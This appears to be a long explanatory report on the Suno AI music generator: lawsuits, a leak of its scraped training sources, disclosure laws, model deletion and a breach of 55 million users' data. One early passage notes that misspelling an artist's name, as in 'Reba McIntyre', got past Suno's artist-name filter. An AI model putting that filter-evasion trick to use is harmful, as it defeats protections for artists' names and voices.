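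Elvis Presley's estate and the owners of his music rights sued Suno in California on 6 November, accusing it of infringing copyright and unlawfully using his name, image and likeness, according to *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026). Eminem's publisher sued Suno at about the same time. *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) attributed that suit to the rapper himself, but *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026) attributed it to the owners of the rights to his songs.

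Neither suit seems to depend on the leak, since both are largely about what Suno's model produces. *Suno fait l'objet de deux nouvelles plaintes* (Loupia, 2026) reports the claimants as saying that Suno imitates Presley's voice and copies Eminem's lyrics despite its filter for artists' names. Gerencia 360 had already reported that misspelling a name could get past the filter, since Suno blocked "Reba McEntire" but accepted "Reba McIntyre".

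Presley's side has a claim that the other companies don't, under Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The act, which took effect in 2024, protects a person's voice, including simulations of it, whereas the copyright in Presley's recordings doesn't stop anyone from imitating them. The act can also apply to anyone who supplies a tool primarily meant to imitate people without permission. Suno can argue that its tool is primarily meant for making new songs, so the claim is probably stronger if it focuses on particular imitations of Presley.

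For Eminem's publisher, much depends on how his lyrics got into the songs. If users pasted them in, the songs show only that Suno's filter failed. If Suno produced them from a general prompt, it must have got them from somewhere, and the leaked code could help show where, because it names the lyrics site Genius as a source.

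## What did musicians, their organisations and commentators say?

Few musicians seem to have spoken publicly about the leak. The angriest quotes in the July coverage dated from June, when The Atlantic launched a tool that let musicians search for their songs in datasets that AI developers share. At least two outlets presented those quotes as reactions to the hack. Several artists' organisations had campaigned against Suno earlier in the year, but the coverage includes no statement from them about the leaked code. Most of the direct reaction came from journalists and anonymous commenters.

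### Artists' organisations

The Human Artistry Campaign, the Artist Rights Alliance, the Music Artists Coalition and Britain's Musicians' Union do not appear to have commented on the leak. Nor does Ed Newton-Rex, a composer whose non-profit, Fairly Trained, certifies AI companies for training on licensed work. The July reports quote nobody from United Musicians and Allied Workers, the Ivors Academy or the Featured Artists Coalition. Any of them could have posted on social media or written to their members without the press noticing.

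In February, *Say No to Suno* (Gubitz, Lindvall and colleagues, 2026) had already accused the company of scraping the world's culture without permission and then competing with it. The signatories included Ron Gubitz, who runs the Music Artists Coalition, Helienne Lindvall, president of the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance, and the musicians David Lowery and Tift Merritt. They wanted stronger legal and technological safeguards, and may have felt they had little to add after the leak.

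The signatories also complained that AI songs dilute artists' royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Artist representatives launch 'Say No to Suno' campaign*. The effect is small on Deezer so far, because real people playing AI songs account for less than half a percent of plays. Royalties could be diluted more on services that are worse at catching fraud.

A lead investor in Suno posted, and later deleted, a comment that she was tired of Spotify's recommendations and preferred an endless supply of AI songs. In March, Newton-Rex predicted that the post would "surely be used in court one day" because Suno denies that its songs replace the music it trained on, Futurism's *Slop Charts* reported. On 3 June, the Human Artistry Campaign sponsored a protest plane during Suno's annual meeting in Santa Monica. *As Suno Celebrated a $5.4 Billion Valuation, Artists Took Their Message* (2026),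 published on The Trichordist, a blog that Lowery edits, described the campaign as a demand for consent and payment, not opposition to the technology.

By late June, many of these organisations were directing their complaints at record companies. On 22 June, 29 groups published a letter about AI licensing, after labels and publishers had told artists and songwriters that their work was already part of a deal (The Line of Best Fit, *Global coalition demands consent in music industry AI agreements*, 2026). The signatories wanted artists to get clear information before they had to decide anything. They included the Ivors Academy, the Featured Artists Coalition, the Artist Rights Alliance and the Music Artists Coalition, according to AXS TV.

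The American Federation of Musicians, a union for players in the US and Canada, had already sued Universal and Warner companies. It alleges that they licensed recordings to Suno and Udio without paying or crediting the musicians who played on them. In the week of the leak, Warner asked the court to dismiss the case, Ross reported.

The American Federation of Musicians' autumn campaign, *Human Made Human Paid*, demands consent, credit and compensation whenever AI developers use musicians' work. The union is seeking the same protections in contract talks with the major labels, which were due to resume on 3 November. Of the three demands, credit could be the hardest to get from Suno, which says it deliberately leaves artists' names out of its training metadata.

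### The Atlantic's databases

Reisner (2026), in *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music*, reported on 14 June that AI developers were sharing four large music datasets. The largest covers 12 million tracks, which would take 91 years to play. It came from LAION, a German non-profit that compiles data for research, and contains YouTube links instead of audio. Schmahl (2026), in *AI Training Data 2026*, explained that developers can use automated tools to fetch the songs from such links.

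| | The Atlantic's databases | The leak |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 June 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| Contents | More than 21 million tracks, searchable by artist | Nine collections, listed by hours of audio |
| Link to Suno | None shown | Suno's own code |
| What musicians could look up | Their own songs | Nothing about their own songs |

The singer SZA wrote on Instagram that AI had trained on 238 of her songs, and that she was certain some were unreleased (Paste's *SZA, Kenny Beats speak out against their catalogs being used*). On 20 June, the producer Kenneth Blume, formerly known as Kenny Beats, told Suno's staff that he couldn't imagine "stealing from countless struggling musicians" for a living, mxdwn (2026) reported. Others who found their work included the Berlin musician Hainbach, with 151 songs in one dataset, and the producer sophia_hjkl, whose 138 tracks were nearly everything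 she had made between 2017 and 2024.

DJ Sabrina the Teenage DJ found 22 of her songs in AI training data. According to Interspace Music's *21 Million Copyrighted Songs Found in AI Training Datasets*, she asked people who thought her music sounded like AI slop whether they had considered that Suno was using a dataset with her songs in it.

These musicians had good reason to suspect Suno, but the databases were poor evidence against it. *Artists can now check whether their music has been used* (Ross, 2026) reports that The Atlantic itself warned users that finding a song there is "not definitive proof that it was used". Reisner linked only Google and Stability AI to any of the four datasets. Both used the Free Music Archive, which is not on Suno's leaked list. The Nashville public radio station WPLN was more careful than many, reporting only that Suno could have used the datasets.

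The largest dataset was also released too late to be a source for Suno's first models, though Suno could have used it later. LAION released it in November 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Four music datasets holding millions of tracks are being shared*, three months after Suno told a court that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings.

Suno's admission in that court filing is much stronger evidence. If the company trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, it probably used most songs that anyone could play freely online at the time, whether or not The Atlantic's tool can find them.

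Even so, the databases clearly provoked more musicians than the leak did, most likely because musicians could look themselves up in them. Nobody could do that with the leak's 113,879 hours of unnamed audio. CDM's *Music in training sets is the new Spotify Wrapped* (2026) compared the search results to the listening summaries that Spotify users share every year. Musicians who had already accused Suno in June of stealing their songs also had little reason to repeat the accusation four weeks later.

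### Independent musicians' lawsuits

Record label owner Vince Valholla said in June that artists and labels could not fight back until the major labels' cases were over, as giacomo.mov reported in *20 Million Songs Exposed in AI Training Data*, a post on the blog of a company that sells AI music videos. He was too pessimistic, because independent musicians had been suing Suno for a year. They need their own cases because Universal and Sony are claiming only for recordings they control, and if those labels settle, as Warner did, independents may get nothing.

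Most of the country musician Tony Justice's proposed class action survived Suno's motion to dismiss in August. The case would let a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of many others. A judge still has to approve the class, and Suno will probably argue that ownership differs too much from song to song.

On 30 June, shortly before the leak, Houghton (2026) reported in *Suno Offers Cash As Formidable Lawyer Joins Artists' Lawsuit* that the attorneys behind the "largest cash settlement in history" had joined the independent artists' case. He presumably meant Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which is a record only for copyright cases.

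Suno would struggle to afford a similar deal. At Anthropic's rate of about $3,000 a work, the two million clips in the leaked youtube_music file would cost $6 billion, more than Suno's valuation in June. A settlement would have to pay less per song or leave most songs out. Anthropic's settlement covered only books with registered copyrights, a condition many independent musicians wouldn't meet.

That same week, Suno offered independent artists cash grants through a programme called Spark. Its terms required recipients to promote Suno and never criticise it, according to Stereogum's *$5.4B AI Music Company Suno Announces Indie Incubator* (2026). Anyone who had accepted could not have complained about the leak two weeks later without breaking those terms, but Spark was too new to explain much of the silence.

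The American Dollar, an instrumental duo, made one of the more concrete claims of harm when they alleged in a May lawsuit that Suno had cut their licensing revenue by nearly 80%. The timing alone doesn't prove that Suno was responsible, because other AI generators appeared in the same period and licensing income can fall for many reasons. But instrumental music for videos and advertisements is the kind that buyers could most easily replace with generated tracks. One former Suno subscriber, commenting on Slashdot about 404 Media's report, thought the tool best suited to jingles and background music for games. If the duo can show that their customers switched to generated tracks, they would have the kind of evidence of market harm that the authors suing Meta lacked.

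Jason Isbell and David Lowery made a different complaint in a proposed class action, which Houghton (2026) covered on 8 September in *Suno steals Artist Identities, Jason Isbell wants to stop it*. They accuse Suno of exploiting artists' identities, which copyright in a recording doesn't protect. The leak might help their case a little because it showed that Suno's programs searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, which suggests Suno specifically wanted voices. However, clean vocals are useful for teaching a model to sing at all, so the searches don't show that Suno meant to copy any particular singer.

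### Was it theft?

Dellinger (2026) summed up the leak in Gizmodo's *AI Music App Suno Got Hacked*: "That's a lot of artists not getting paid." Others went further and called Suno's training theft, which is legally the wrong word. In 1985 the US Supreme Court held that bootleg Elvis Presley records were not stolen goods under a federal law on transporting stolen property, because infringing a copyright doesn't take it away from its owner. US courts have not decided whether Suno's training infringed copyright.

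The word is easier to defend as a moral complaint. Suno took something valuable without asking or paying, and mainly disputes that it had to do either. Its best answer is that anyone could play the music, which the former subscriber on Slashdot also argued.

Making a song free to hear, or free for some uses, doesn't give everyone permission to build a product from it. The guitarist Derek Clegg has shared his home recordings on the Free Music Archive for more than 15 years, and more than 250 of them are in the dataset Reisner found. People can use them in personal videos if they credit him, but he charges anyone who expects to make money from them. Clegg told Reisner that he would opt out of AI training if he could, and that what AI companies do "seems like theft".

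Many commenters were unsurprised. One on Slashdot compared the shock to licking a dead battery. They were right not to be surprised by the copying, which Suno had admitted two years earlier, but few could have known about the podcasts or the sizes of the collections. They may also still have thought that Suno did something wrong.

A Reddit user quoted by TechRadar thought that "every LLM in existence" had done the same. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots, but people make the same argument about music generators. The argument is partly true. 404 Media had already reported that Nvidia and the video company Runway scraped YouTube, and YouTube creators are suing several larger companies over similar claims. But Google's Magenta team says it trained one of its music models on licensed stock audio, and Suno now says it has a model trained without unlicensed label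 recordings.

Even if the argument were true, it would also be a weak defence, since a common practice can still be unlawful. But it raises a fair point about whom the public blames. Schmahl noted that companies that keep their training data completely secret never appear in investigations like The Atlantic's. Suno's collections became public because one of its employees picked up a computer worm, and a competitor with better security may have taken just as much.

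Another Slashdot commenter said YouTube had no right to complain, because it owed its early success partly to users who uploaded copyrighted material. Even if that is right, it doesn't weaken the musicians' complaints, because they could have lost out both times.

### Learning and copying

Mikey Shulman, Suno's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that "learning is not infringing". He compared Suno's training to a kid listening obsessively to rock music and then writing new rock songs, as MusicRadar recalled in its report on the leak. Supporters of AI music made almost the same comparison in openletter.earth's *Open Letter in Support of Responsible AI Music Innovation* (2025), using the example of a child learning guitar from the Beatles.

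Shulman is right that nobody owns a style. A songwriter can learn from every rock record without owing their makers anything, as long as the new songs don't copy protected parts of the old ones. If copyright covered style too, the owners of a few old catalogues could control whole genres.

The comparison with a kid who listens to the radio fails because the kid doesn't make copies, whereas Suno saved songs as files and then trained on them. If the kid had ripped two million songs from YouTube onto a hard drive, the labels could sue over the files, however much the kid had learned from them. Suno therefore still needs fair use to excuse the copies, though learning can be part of that defence, and Judge Alsup accepted a similar comparison in the Anthropic case.

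Under copyright law, a song in someone's memory isn't a copy, but a song that people can retrieve from a model on a server may be. The Munich court found that Suno's model contained copies of six songs. Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026), a copyright blog's weekly round-up, cautioned on the day of the ruling that the full decision was not yet public and that Suno could appeal. The finding is a serious problem for Shulman's argument where a model can reproduce a song, but it has little bearing on songs from which the model learned only general patterns.

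One Slashdot commenter argued that scale makes the difference, because no person can hear millions of songs and then produce millions more on demand. The gap in listening isn't that large, though. Someone who played music for four hours a day for 50 years would hear about 73,000 hours of it, with many repeats. The leaked list is about five times as long, although Suno trained on more than the list contains.

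GEMA's chief executive says Suno's users make about seven million songs a day, while even a very prolific songwriter might finish a few hundred a year. This difference in scale supports the labels' claim that Suno harms their market, but it can't settle whether training counts as copying.

Another commenter asked whether someone could legally scrape Suno and sell the results. Reselling the songs is a separate question, but under Shulman's principle that learning is not infringing, Suno would have no obvious copyright objection to a competitor that trained a model on them.

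### Suno's users and their data

Some of the people defending Suno on Slashdot made music with it. One used its songs as starting points for their own tracks, produced with free software. A former subscriber enjoyed hearing the tool sing lyrics they had written, but got only four or five really different arrangements from dozens of attempts at an "Irish jig". Another commenter agreed that AI learns much as people do, but still thought Suno "blatantly" used Billie Eilish's voice. A handful of anonymous, self-selected commenters can't represent Suno's two million subscribers.

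Some customers confirmed to 404 Media that nobody had told them about the breach, in which customer data was stolen. Nialler9's *Suno hack alleges the AI music generator scraped Youtube, Deezer, podcasts* added that they were unhappy about it. Music Business Worldwide reported that Suno had decided in November 2025 that individual notifications "were not warranted under applicable privacy laws". There is little evidence of how many customers were unhappy, or whether they cared more about their data than about the musicians.

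Early reports of the breach mentioned hundreds of thousands of customers, but on 20 July Have I Been Pwned listed more than 55 million email addresses. Three days later, *Suno Confirms Breach That Reportedly Impacted 55.3 Million Users* (Varvaris, 2026) opened with the customers rather than the music.

Suno had said "no sensitive personal information was compromised". For most people the hacker apparently got only an email address or phone number, but tens of thousands of payment records also included names, home addresses and partial card details. Suno may be using "sensitive" in a narrow legal sense, though many customers would surely use it more broadly.

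### Mistakes in the coverage

TechRadar reported in its headline that critics had called Suno's scraping "staggering theft", but the phrase came from a single Reddit user. ArtistDirect's *Suno AI Scraped Over Two Million Songs in 2023-24 Hack* (2026) misdated the hack in its headline, using the years the code dates from, but gave the right date in the article. Nialler9 wrote that Suno had scraped "tens of thousands of hours" of music, but the leaked list adds up to about 382,000 hours.

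The most common change was from "clips" to "songs". The file counts "music clips", but 404 Media itself opened its report with "millions of songs", and The Next Web's *A hack just showed how Suno's AI music was really built* put songs in its headline. This is probably harmless, because most of the clips seem to have been whole songs. Ross slightly overstated what the file shows by reporting that Suno had used all of them for training, because the file records only that Suno had collected them.

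The June coverage had worse errors. Hypebeast's *Bad Bunny, Taylor Swift Among 21 Million Artists* reported 21 million tracks as 21 million artists. Gadget Review's *Millions of Copyrighted Songs Were Fed to AI Music Generators* claimed the databases verified that all those songs had been used to train AI, an assumption The Atlantic had expressly warned against.

The most misleading coverage in July suggested that Kenny Beats was responding to the hack. ArtistDirect included his criticism of Suno in its article on the hack without mentioning that he had made it in June. Nialler9 said he was reacting to the news and quoted him as saying that Suno had used a dataset with 22 of his songs. DJ Sabrina had said this in June, about The Atlantic's tool. Readers could easily have concluded that a well-known producer had found his own songs in the leaked files, but the published files don't name any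 of them.

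## What would accountability require, and how much of it has happened?

People who want to hold Suno to account are asking for at least five things, and have got very little of most of them. By early December 2026, Suno had signed licences with three large music companies. It had told the public little about its training data beyond what a lawsuit or a hacker had already revealed, and there was no public sign that it had deleted any recordings or models.

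| Demand | Who has made it | Main rules | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the training data | Koda, Reservoir, the RIAA, artists' groups | California's AB 2013, the EU's AI Act | A notice that names no website |
| Get consent and pay | Almost every critic of Suno | Copyright law, with fair use undecided in the US | Three licensing deals, and a German ruling that may not be final |
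| Delete copies and models | Reservoir, Round Hill | Section 503 of US copyright law | No known order to destroy anything |
| Pay penalties | Labels, publishers, independent musicians | Statutory damages | None awarded |
| Tell customers about the breach | Suno's customers | State breach laws, the EU's GDPR | No general notice, two proposed class actions |

### California's disclosure law

When the labels asked Suno about its training data before suing in 2024, it called the data "confidential business information", according to UMG Recordings. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), known as AB 2013, now requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The first deadline was 1 January 2026, and the law covers systems released since the start of 2022, which includes all of Suno's. Developers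 must also post a summary before each new release or substantial change.

The summary has to cover twelve items. Music Business Worldwide reported that Suno pointed to its filing under this law when 404 Media asked about the leak. The table compares Suno's notice for its music models, as it stood in early December 2026, with the leaked code.

| What the law asks for | Suno's notice | The leaked code |
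|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Users' content and activity, licensed content, instrument samples, metadata from language models | YouTube Music (apparently two sets), Pond5, IMSLP, Genius, Deezer, Jamendo, Freesound, MuseScore |
| Amount | Over 100 million music files | 381,813 hours, with 2,013,545 clips in one file |
| Copyright status | May be public domain, open source or protected | Not stated, but several sources carry modern commercial music |
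| Bought or licensed | Some content licensed through partnerships | No licences in the published details |
| Cleaning | Removal of junk and low-quality data | "non-music will be filtered out" |
| Collection period | 2023 onwards | Code apparently from 2023 and 2024 |

Of the nine collections on the leaked list, only Freesound plausibly matches anything described in Suno's notice. Freesound is a library of sound clips, and Suno says it used publicly available instrument samples, though for a model that doesn't generate music. Nothing in the notice corresponds to YouTube, Deezer or Genius. The notice's "licensed content" category wouldn't cover Jamendo's academic collection either, because Suno describes that category as content it acquired through partnerships.

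Suno says in the notice that it has collected data for its music models since 2023 and began using it soon afterwards. The notice therefore covers the same years as the leaked code, but it omits nearly all of what the code contains.

Suno has probably rewritten its music notice. Its help site marks the page as edited. In July its spokesperson said the company had already disclosed its use of music from third-party websites, and Suno's notice for speech models has a nearly identical sentence about audio. The music notice very likely had a similar sentence in July, and Suno could have removed it when v6 replaced the older models. This may have been legal, since AB 2013 doesn't expressly require a developer to keep an old notice online after it withdraws a model. But if Suno did remove the sentence, the public record of how it built its earlier models got shorter after the leak.

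If this is right, even the earlier wording named no website, and it is unclear whether the law requires names. "Sources or owners" suggests that it does, but "high-level summary" suggests that categories are enough. Tene, in *California's AB 2013*, reads "datasets" broadly enough to include individual copyrighted works. Nobody could list the owners of tens of millions of songs in a summary, so a court would surely accept less. Naming the websites is much easier, and one of Suno's programmers listed seven sources in a single comment.

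The notice's file count, "over 100 million", is also very imprecise. The law allows general ranges, and this one would be accurate even for a dataset of ten billion files. If Suno's users make seven million songs a day, as GEMA's chief executive says, they produce 100 million in about two weeks.

AB 2013 has no penalty clause. California's attorney general could probably enforce it under the state's general law on unfair business practices, which allows up to $2,500 per violation, but has not publicly done so against Suno. The law was written mainly for consumers rather than musicians; according to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*, the law's sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted them to be able to "better evaluate if they have confidence" in an AI system. Broad categories may be enough for a customer choosing a music generator, but a songwriter who wants to know about particular songs wouldn't find out from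 Suno's notice even if it had named every site.

### The EU's summary and the TRAIN Act

The European Union's AI Act could bring out more detail, because it requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template asks them to list the websites they scraped most, normally the top 10% by amount of content. YouTube would certainly be on that list for any model trained on the leaked collections. Companies that don't comply can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

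But Suno may not have to publish a summary. The Commission's guidelines on what counts as "general-purpose" concentrate on models that generate language, images or video, and it is debatable whether a model that generates songs with lyrics qualifies. Models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, and Suno, which has said it is retiring its older models, may do so before then. If v6 really was trained without scraped music, YouTube wouldn't appear in its summary.

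The U.S. Senate's *TRAIN Act* (2025) would let copyright owners demand AI developers' training records without first filing a lawsuit. According to Congress.wiki's summary of the bill, a musician would swear that they reasonably believed a developer had used their work and that they wanted the records only to protect their copyright. If the paperwork was in order, a court clerk would have to issue a subpoena. The developer would have to hand over the records promptly, and the musician would have to keep them confidential. If the developer refused, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

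The subpoena would help independent musicians a lot, since most can't afford the kind of search Universal and Sony carried out. Suno's 2024 admission about its training data should be enough to support a reasonable belief that it used their music. The weak point is the penalty for refusing, which is a presumption of copying. That would deter a company that denied using someone's music, but Suno mostly doesn't deny it and relies on fair use, so it could ignore a subpoena and lose little.

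There is no sign that the leak won the bill new support. Senator Peter Welch's office (2025) had listed the RIAA, the Human Artistry Campaign and the Recording Academy among the bill's backers a year before the leak. More than 20 artists discussed it with senators in April 2026 (Senator Peter Welch's office, *Welch and Blackburn Host 20+ Music Artists on Capitol Hill*, 2026). A House version followed the Senate bill in January 2026. Its sponsors said that "nothing in the law requires" AI companies to share how they train (Representative Dean's office, *Dean, Moran Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators from Unauthorized AI Training*). That was true of federal law, but California's disclosure deadline had just passed.

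*How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) still listed the TRAIN Act as a proposal on 26 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Did it take a crime to bring this out?

Most of the public learned about Pond5, Deezer and the podcasts from a hacker, even though Suno had faced a major lawsuit for two years and a state disclosure law for six months. 404 Media called the material "a rare look at exactly how AI models and tools are built". Koda made a related complaint when it sued in November 2025, saying it was "unacceptable" that rights holders had to go to court to make Suno pay.

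The objection is too strong if it means that lawful methods had failed completely. The labels got Suno's audio files through the court, which is far better than a list of folder names, but they needed expensive lawyers and experts. Lawful journalism had also made some progress, through The Atlantic's investigation in June.

So ordinary disclosure worked for companies that could afford to sue, but hardly at all for anyone else. A hack is still a terrible substitute for disclosure. This one produced old, incomplete files and exposed the personal data of more than 55 million people who had nothing to do with the scraping.

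A modest change to California's law would have achieved much of this. If the law had required developers to name the main websites they collected from and keep old notices online, musicians could have read most of Suno's list in January 2026. They probably still wouldn't have learned about the proxies or the searches for a cappella versions.

### Consent and payment

Artists' groups and collecting societies usually ask for consent and payment together, but lawmakers could grant one without the other. Giella's list of options for Congress includes compulsory licensing and opt-outs. Under a compulsory licence, Suno would pay a set rate and musicians couldn't refuse. US cover versions already work this way: anyone may record a released song if they pay whoever holds the songwriting rights. Under an opt-out, musicians could refuse, but those who did nothing might get no money.

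The Trump administration wants Congress to stay out of the fair use question. In March 2026 the White House said it believed training on copyrighted material was legal but that the courts should decide. It also suggested a voluntary system in which rights holders could negotiate with AI companies as a group without breaking antitrust law. This could help independent musicians, who have little bargaining power alone, but Suno would have less reason to join if it didn't need a licence. In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's defence in a copyright case. Bills before Congress would make developers liable for some or all training on copyrighted works, but none has passed.

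The main progress on payment has been Suno's deals with Warner, BMG and Believe, which leave out Universal, Sony and any musician whose label or distributor hasn't signed. Germany has gone furthest towards requiring consent, but so far only for GEMA's six songs.

Koda supports its demand with an estimate, made with the record industry group IFPI Denmark, that AI will cost Danish music 28% of its revenue by 2030. Both organisations have an interest in a high estimate. AI songs still get so few genuine plays on Deezer that listening habits would have to change very quickly to cause a loss that large.

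### Deleting recordings and models

Reservoir has made the most detailed demand for deletion, which extends to copies "retained in training datasets, internal repositories, model weights, and server infrastructure", Music Business Worldwide reported.

To delete a song from its dataset, Suno would first have to find it, perhaps by audio fingerprinting. Fingerprinting would work less well for Reservoir's compositions, because Suno would have to find every cover of "Ring of Fire". Suno would also have to find backups and processed versions of each song. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, Suno's system converts audio into tokens that each represent 10 to 50 thousandths of a second. Deleting the original file would leave those tokens in place.

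The weights are a much harder problem. Each song slightly changes a huge number of them, and the same weights also carry what the model learned from other music, so nobody can pick out the part that is "Ring of Fire". Suno would have three options:

- destroy the model
- train it again from the beginning without the songs
- use "machine unlearning", which adjusts a finished model to weaken its memory of chosen material

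Unlearning is the cheapest option, but it is hard to prove it has worked. GEMA made 176 attempts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". If a model reproduced a song once in that many attempts, someone who tested it 50 times would have a 75% chance of missing it. A filter that blocks the song in the output would be simpler still, but it wouldn't remove the song from the model.

Section 503 of the US Copyright Act lets a court order a losing defendant to destroy infringing copies and any "articles by means of which such copies may be reproduced". Congress was thinking of things like printing plates and master tapes. A model that can play back a memorised song is a bit like a master tape, as Reservoir would presumably argue. The comparison is poor for a song from which the model only learned something about country rhythm.

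A judge would also have to consider whether destroying a model is proportionate to the infringement. Reservoir is suing over 1,050 compositions. If Suno trained on 20 million recordings, including one of each composition, those 1,050 recordings would make up about 0.005% of the total. Destroying a model over that share seems excessive unless many other owners win too. Suno would lose little by destroying its older models, because it has already said it is retiring them. The main dispute would be over v6, and the labels would first have to prove that it inherited something unlawful.

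No US court appears to have ordered a company to destroy an AI model for infringing copyright, but the Federal Trade Commission has got companies to delete models in privacy cases. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum had to delete face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Although that was a settlement, it shows that deleting a model is a workable remedy.

The Munich court came closest to ordering Suno to destroy its model. It ordered Suno to stop storing the six songs "as parameters or other data structures" in the model and to stop offering that model in Germany. Suno could probably satisfy much of the order by taking versions 3.5 and 4 off its German servers and keeping the weights in the United States. GEMA would also have to put up €150,000 in security for each part of the injunction it wanted to enforce before the judgment became final.

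Other courts may not accept that a model's weights contain songs. In November 2025 the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of its training pictures. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Munich finding, since some models memorise more than others, and the Munich judges wrote that not all models memorise their training data. A claimant would therefore have to prove memorisation for each model, and perhaps for each song.

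### Penalties and regulators

Suno has not yet had to pay damages for its training. The labels and publishers are claiming billions of dollars, but the only fixed amount PPC Land reports from the Munich judgment is €5,049.70 for GEMA's pre-trial legal fees, plus interest. Suno must also pay the costs of the case. The damages in that case, and Suno's duty to disclose its revenue, will cover only three of the songs and the chorus of a fourth.

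The judges put the burden on Suno to show where it had got each recording and whether the source had restricted copying. If other courts did the same, an AI company that kept its sources secret would risk losing its case because of it. That risk could do more to encourage disclosure than a summary on a help page.

No regulator appears to have announced an inquiry into Suno. The European Commission has been investigating Google since December 2025 over its use of publishers' and YouTube content for AI, but that is a competition case. The OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026) classes the scraping as a violation of intellectual property rights, but it is an AI-generated database entry, and the OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its view.

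### The 55 million customers

Suno said that "no sensitive personal information was compromised" in the breach. Music Business Worldwide's *Five things to know about Suno’s data breach* reports that 55,282,226 email addresses were stolen. About 24% of them had appeared in earlier breaches, so this was apparently the first for some 42 million addresses. The stolen data also included tens of thousands of payment records from Stripe, which handles Suno's payments. These records contain names, home addresses, purchase amounts, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of customers' cards, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Suno Data Breach* (2026).

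Suno later described this as "a limited amount of information associated with certain users". It's fair to call the information limited for most people, but "certain users" is harder to defend. CPO Magazine's *AI Music Generating Platform Suno Data Breach Affects over 55 Million People* reports that over 100 million people have used Suno, so the breach may have affected about half of them.

Suno may well have been right that privacy law didn't require it to notify most affected Americans individually. Every state has a breach law, but these laws usually cover only certain combinations of data. In Massachusetts, where Suno is based, a company generally has to notify people if it loses their name together with something like a Social Security number, a driving licence number or a payment card number. California's law also covers email addresses, but only when they are lost with a password or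 security answer that would open an account. Have I Been Pwned's description of the leak doesn't mention passwords.

The Stripe records are a closer case because they combine names with part of a card number. Some states address this directly, such as Ohio, which treats a card number as redacted if no more than the last four digits are visible. Suno would therefore have a good argument even for these customers, but it would have to check the law of every state where they live.

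Suno's argument is much weaker in Europe. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers any information about an identifiable person, which includes most email addresses, and it applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. A company must tell a regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It has to tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high. Suno could argue that the risk wasn't high, but it would struggle to show that the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk, because a hacker had taken names, home addresses and card details. Fines for failing to report can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Suno's statement was about individual notices, so it may have told a European regulator privately.

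Suno could have told its customers anyway. The main danger from data like this is that someone who knows what a customer paid Suno and the last four digits of their card could write a convincing fake email. A short warning would have helped customers spot one. It would also have alerted the labels' lawyers that somebody had stolen Suno's source code, though there is no evidence that this influenced Suno's decision not to send one.

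Two customers, Alec Pilavian and Frank Rugnetta, have filed proposed class actions in Massachusetts. Pilavian sued on 24 July, accusing Suno of "cheap, ineffective security measures" and asking for damages and at least ten years of credit monitoring. Complete Music Update's *Two class action lawsuits filed over Suno’s big data breach* (2026) lists the claims as negligence, breach of an implied contract, breach of the duty of good faith, and unjust enrichment. None of these claims depends on the notification laws, so Suno could lose even if it is right about notice.

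The customers' biggest difficulty will be showing harm. The federal appeals court for Massachusetts let a data breach case go ahead in 2023 partly because of the risk of future misuse, but the thieves in that case had taken Social Security numbers. Credit monitoring mostly catches people who open accounts in someone else's name, which is hard to do with only an email address. Customers who appear in the Stripe records have a better case than the millions who lost only an email address, and a judge might not want to put both groups in one class. Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling by early December. Suno says it has hired an outside security expert to audit its initial findings about the breach.
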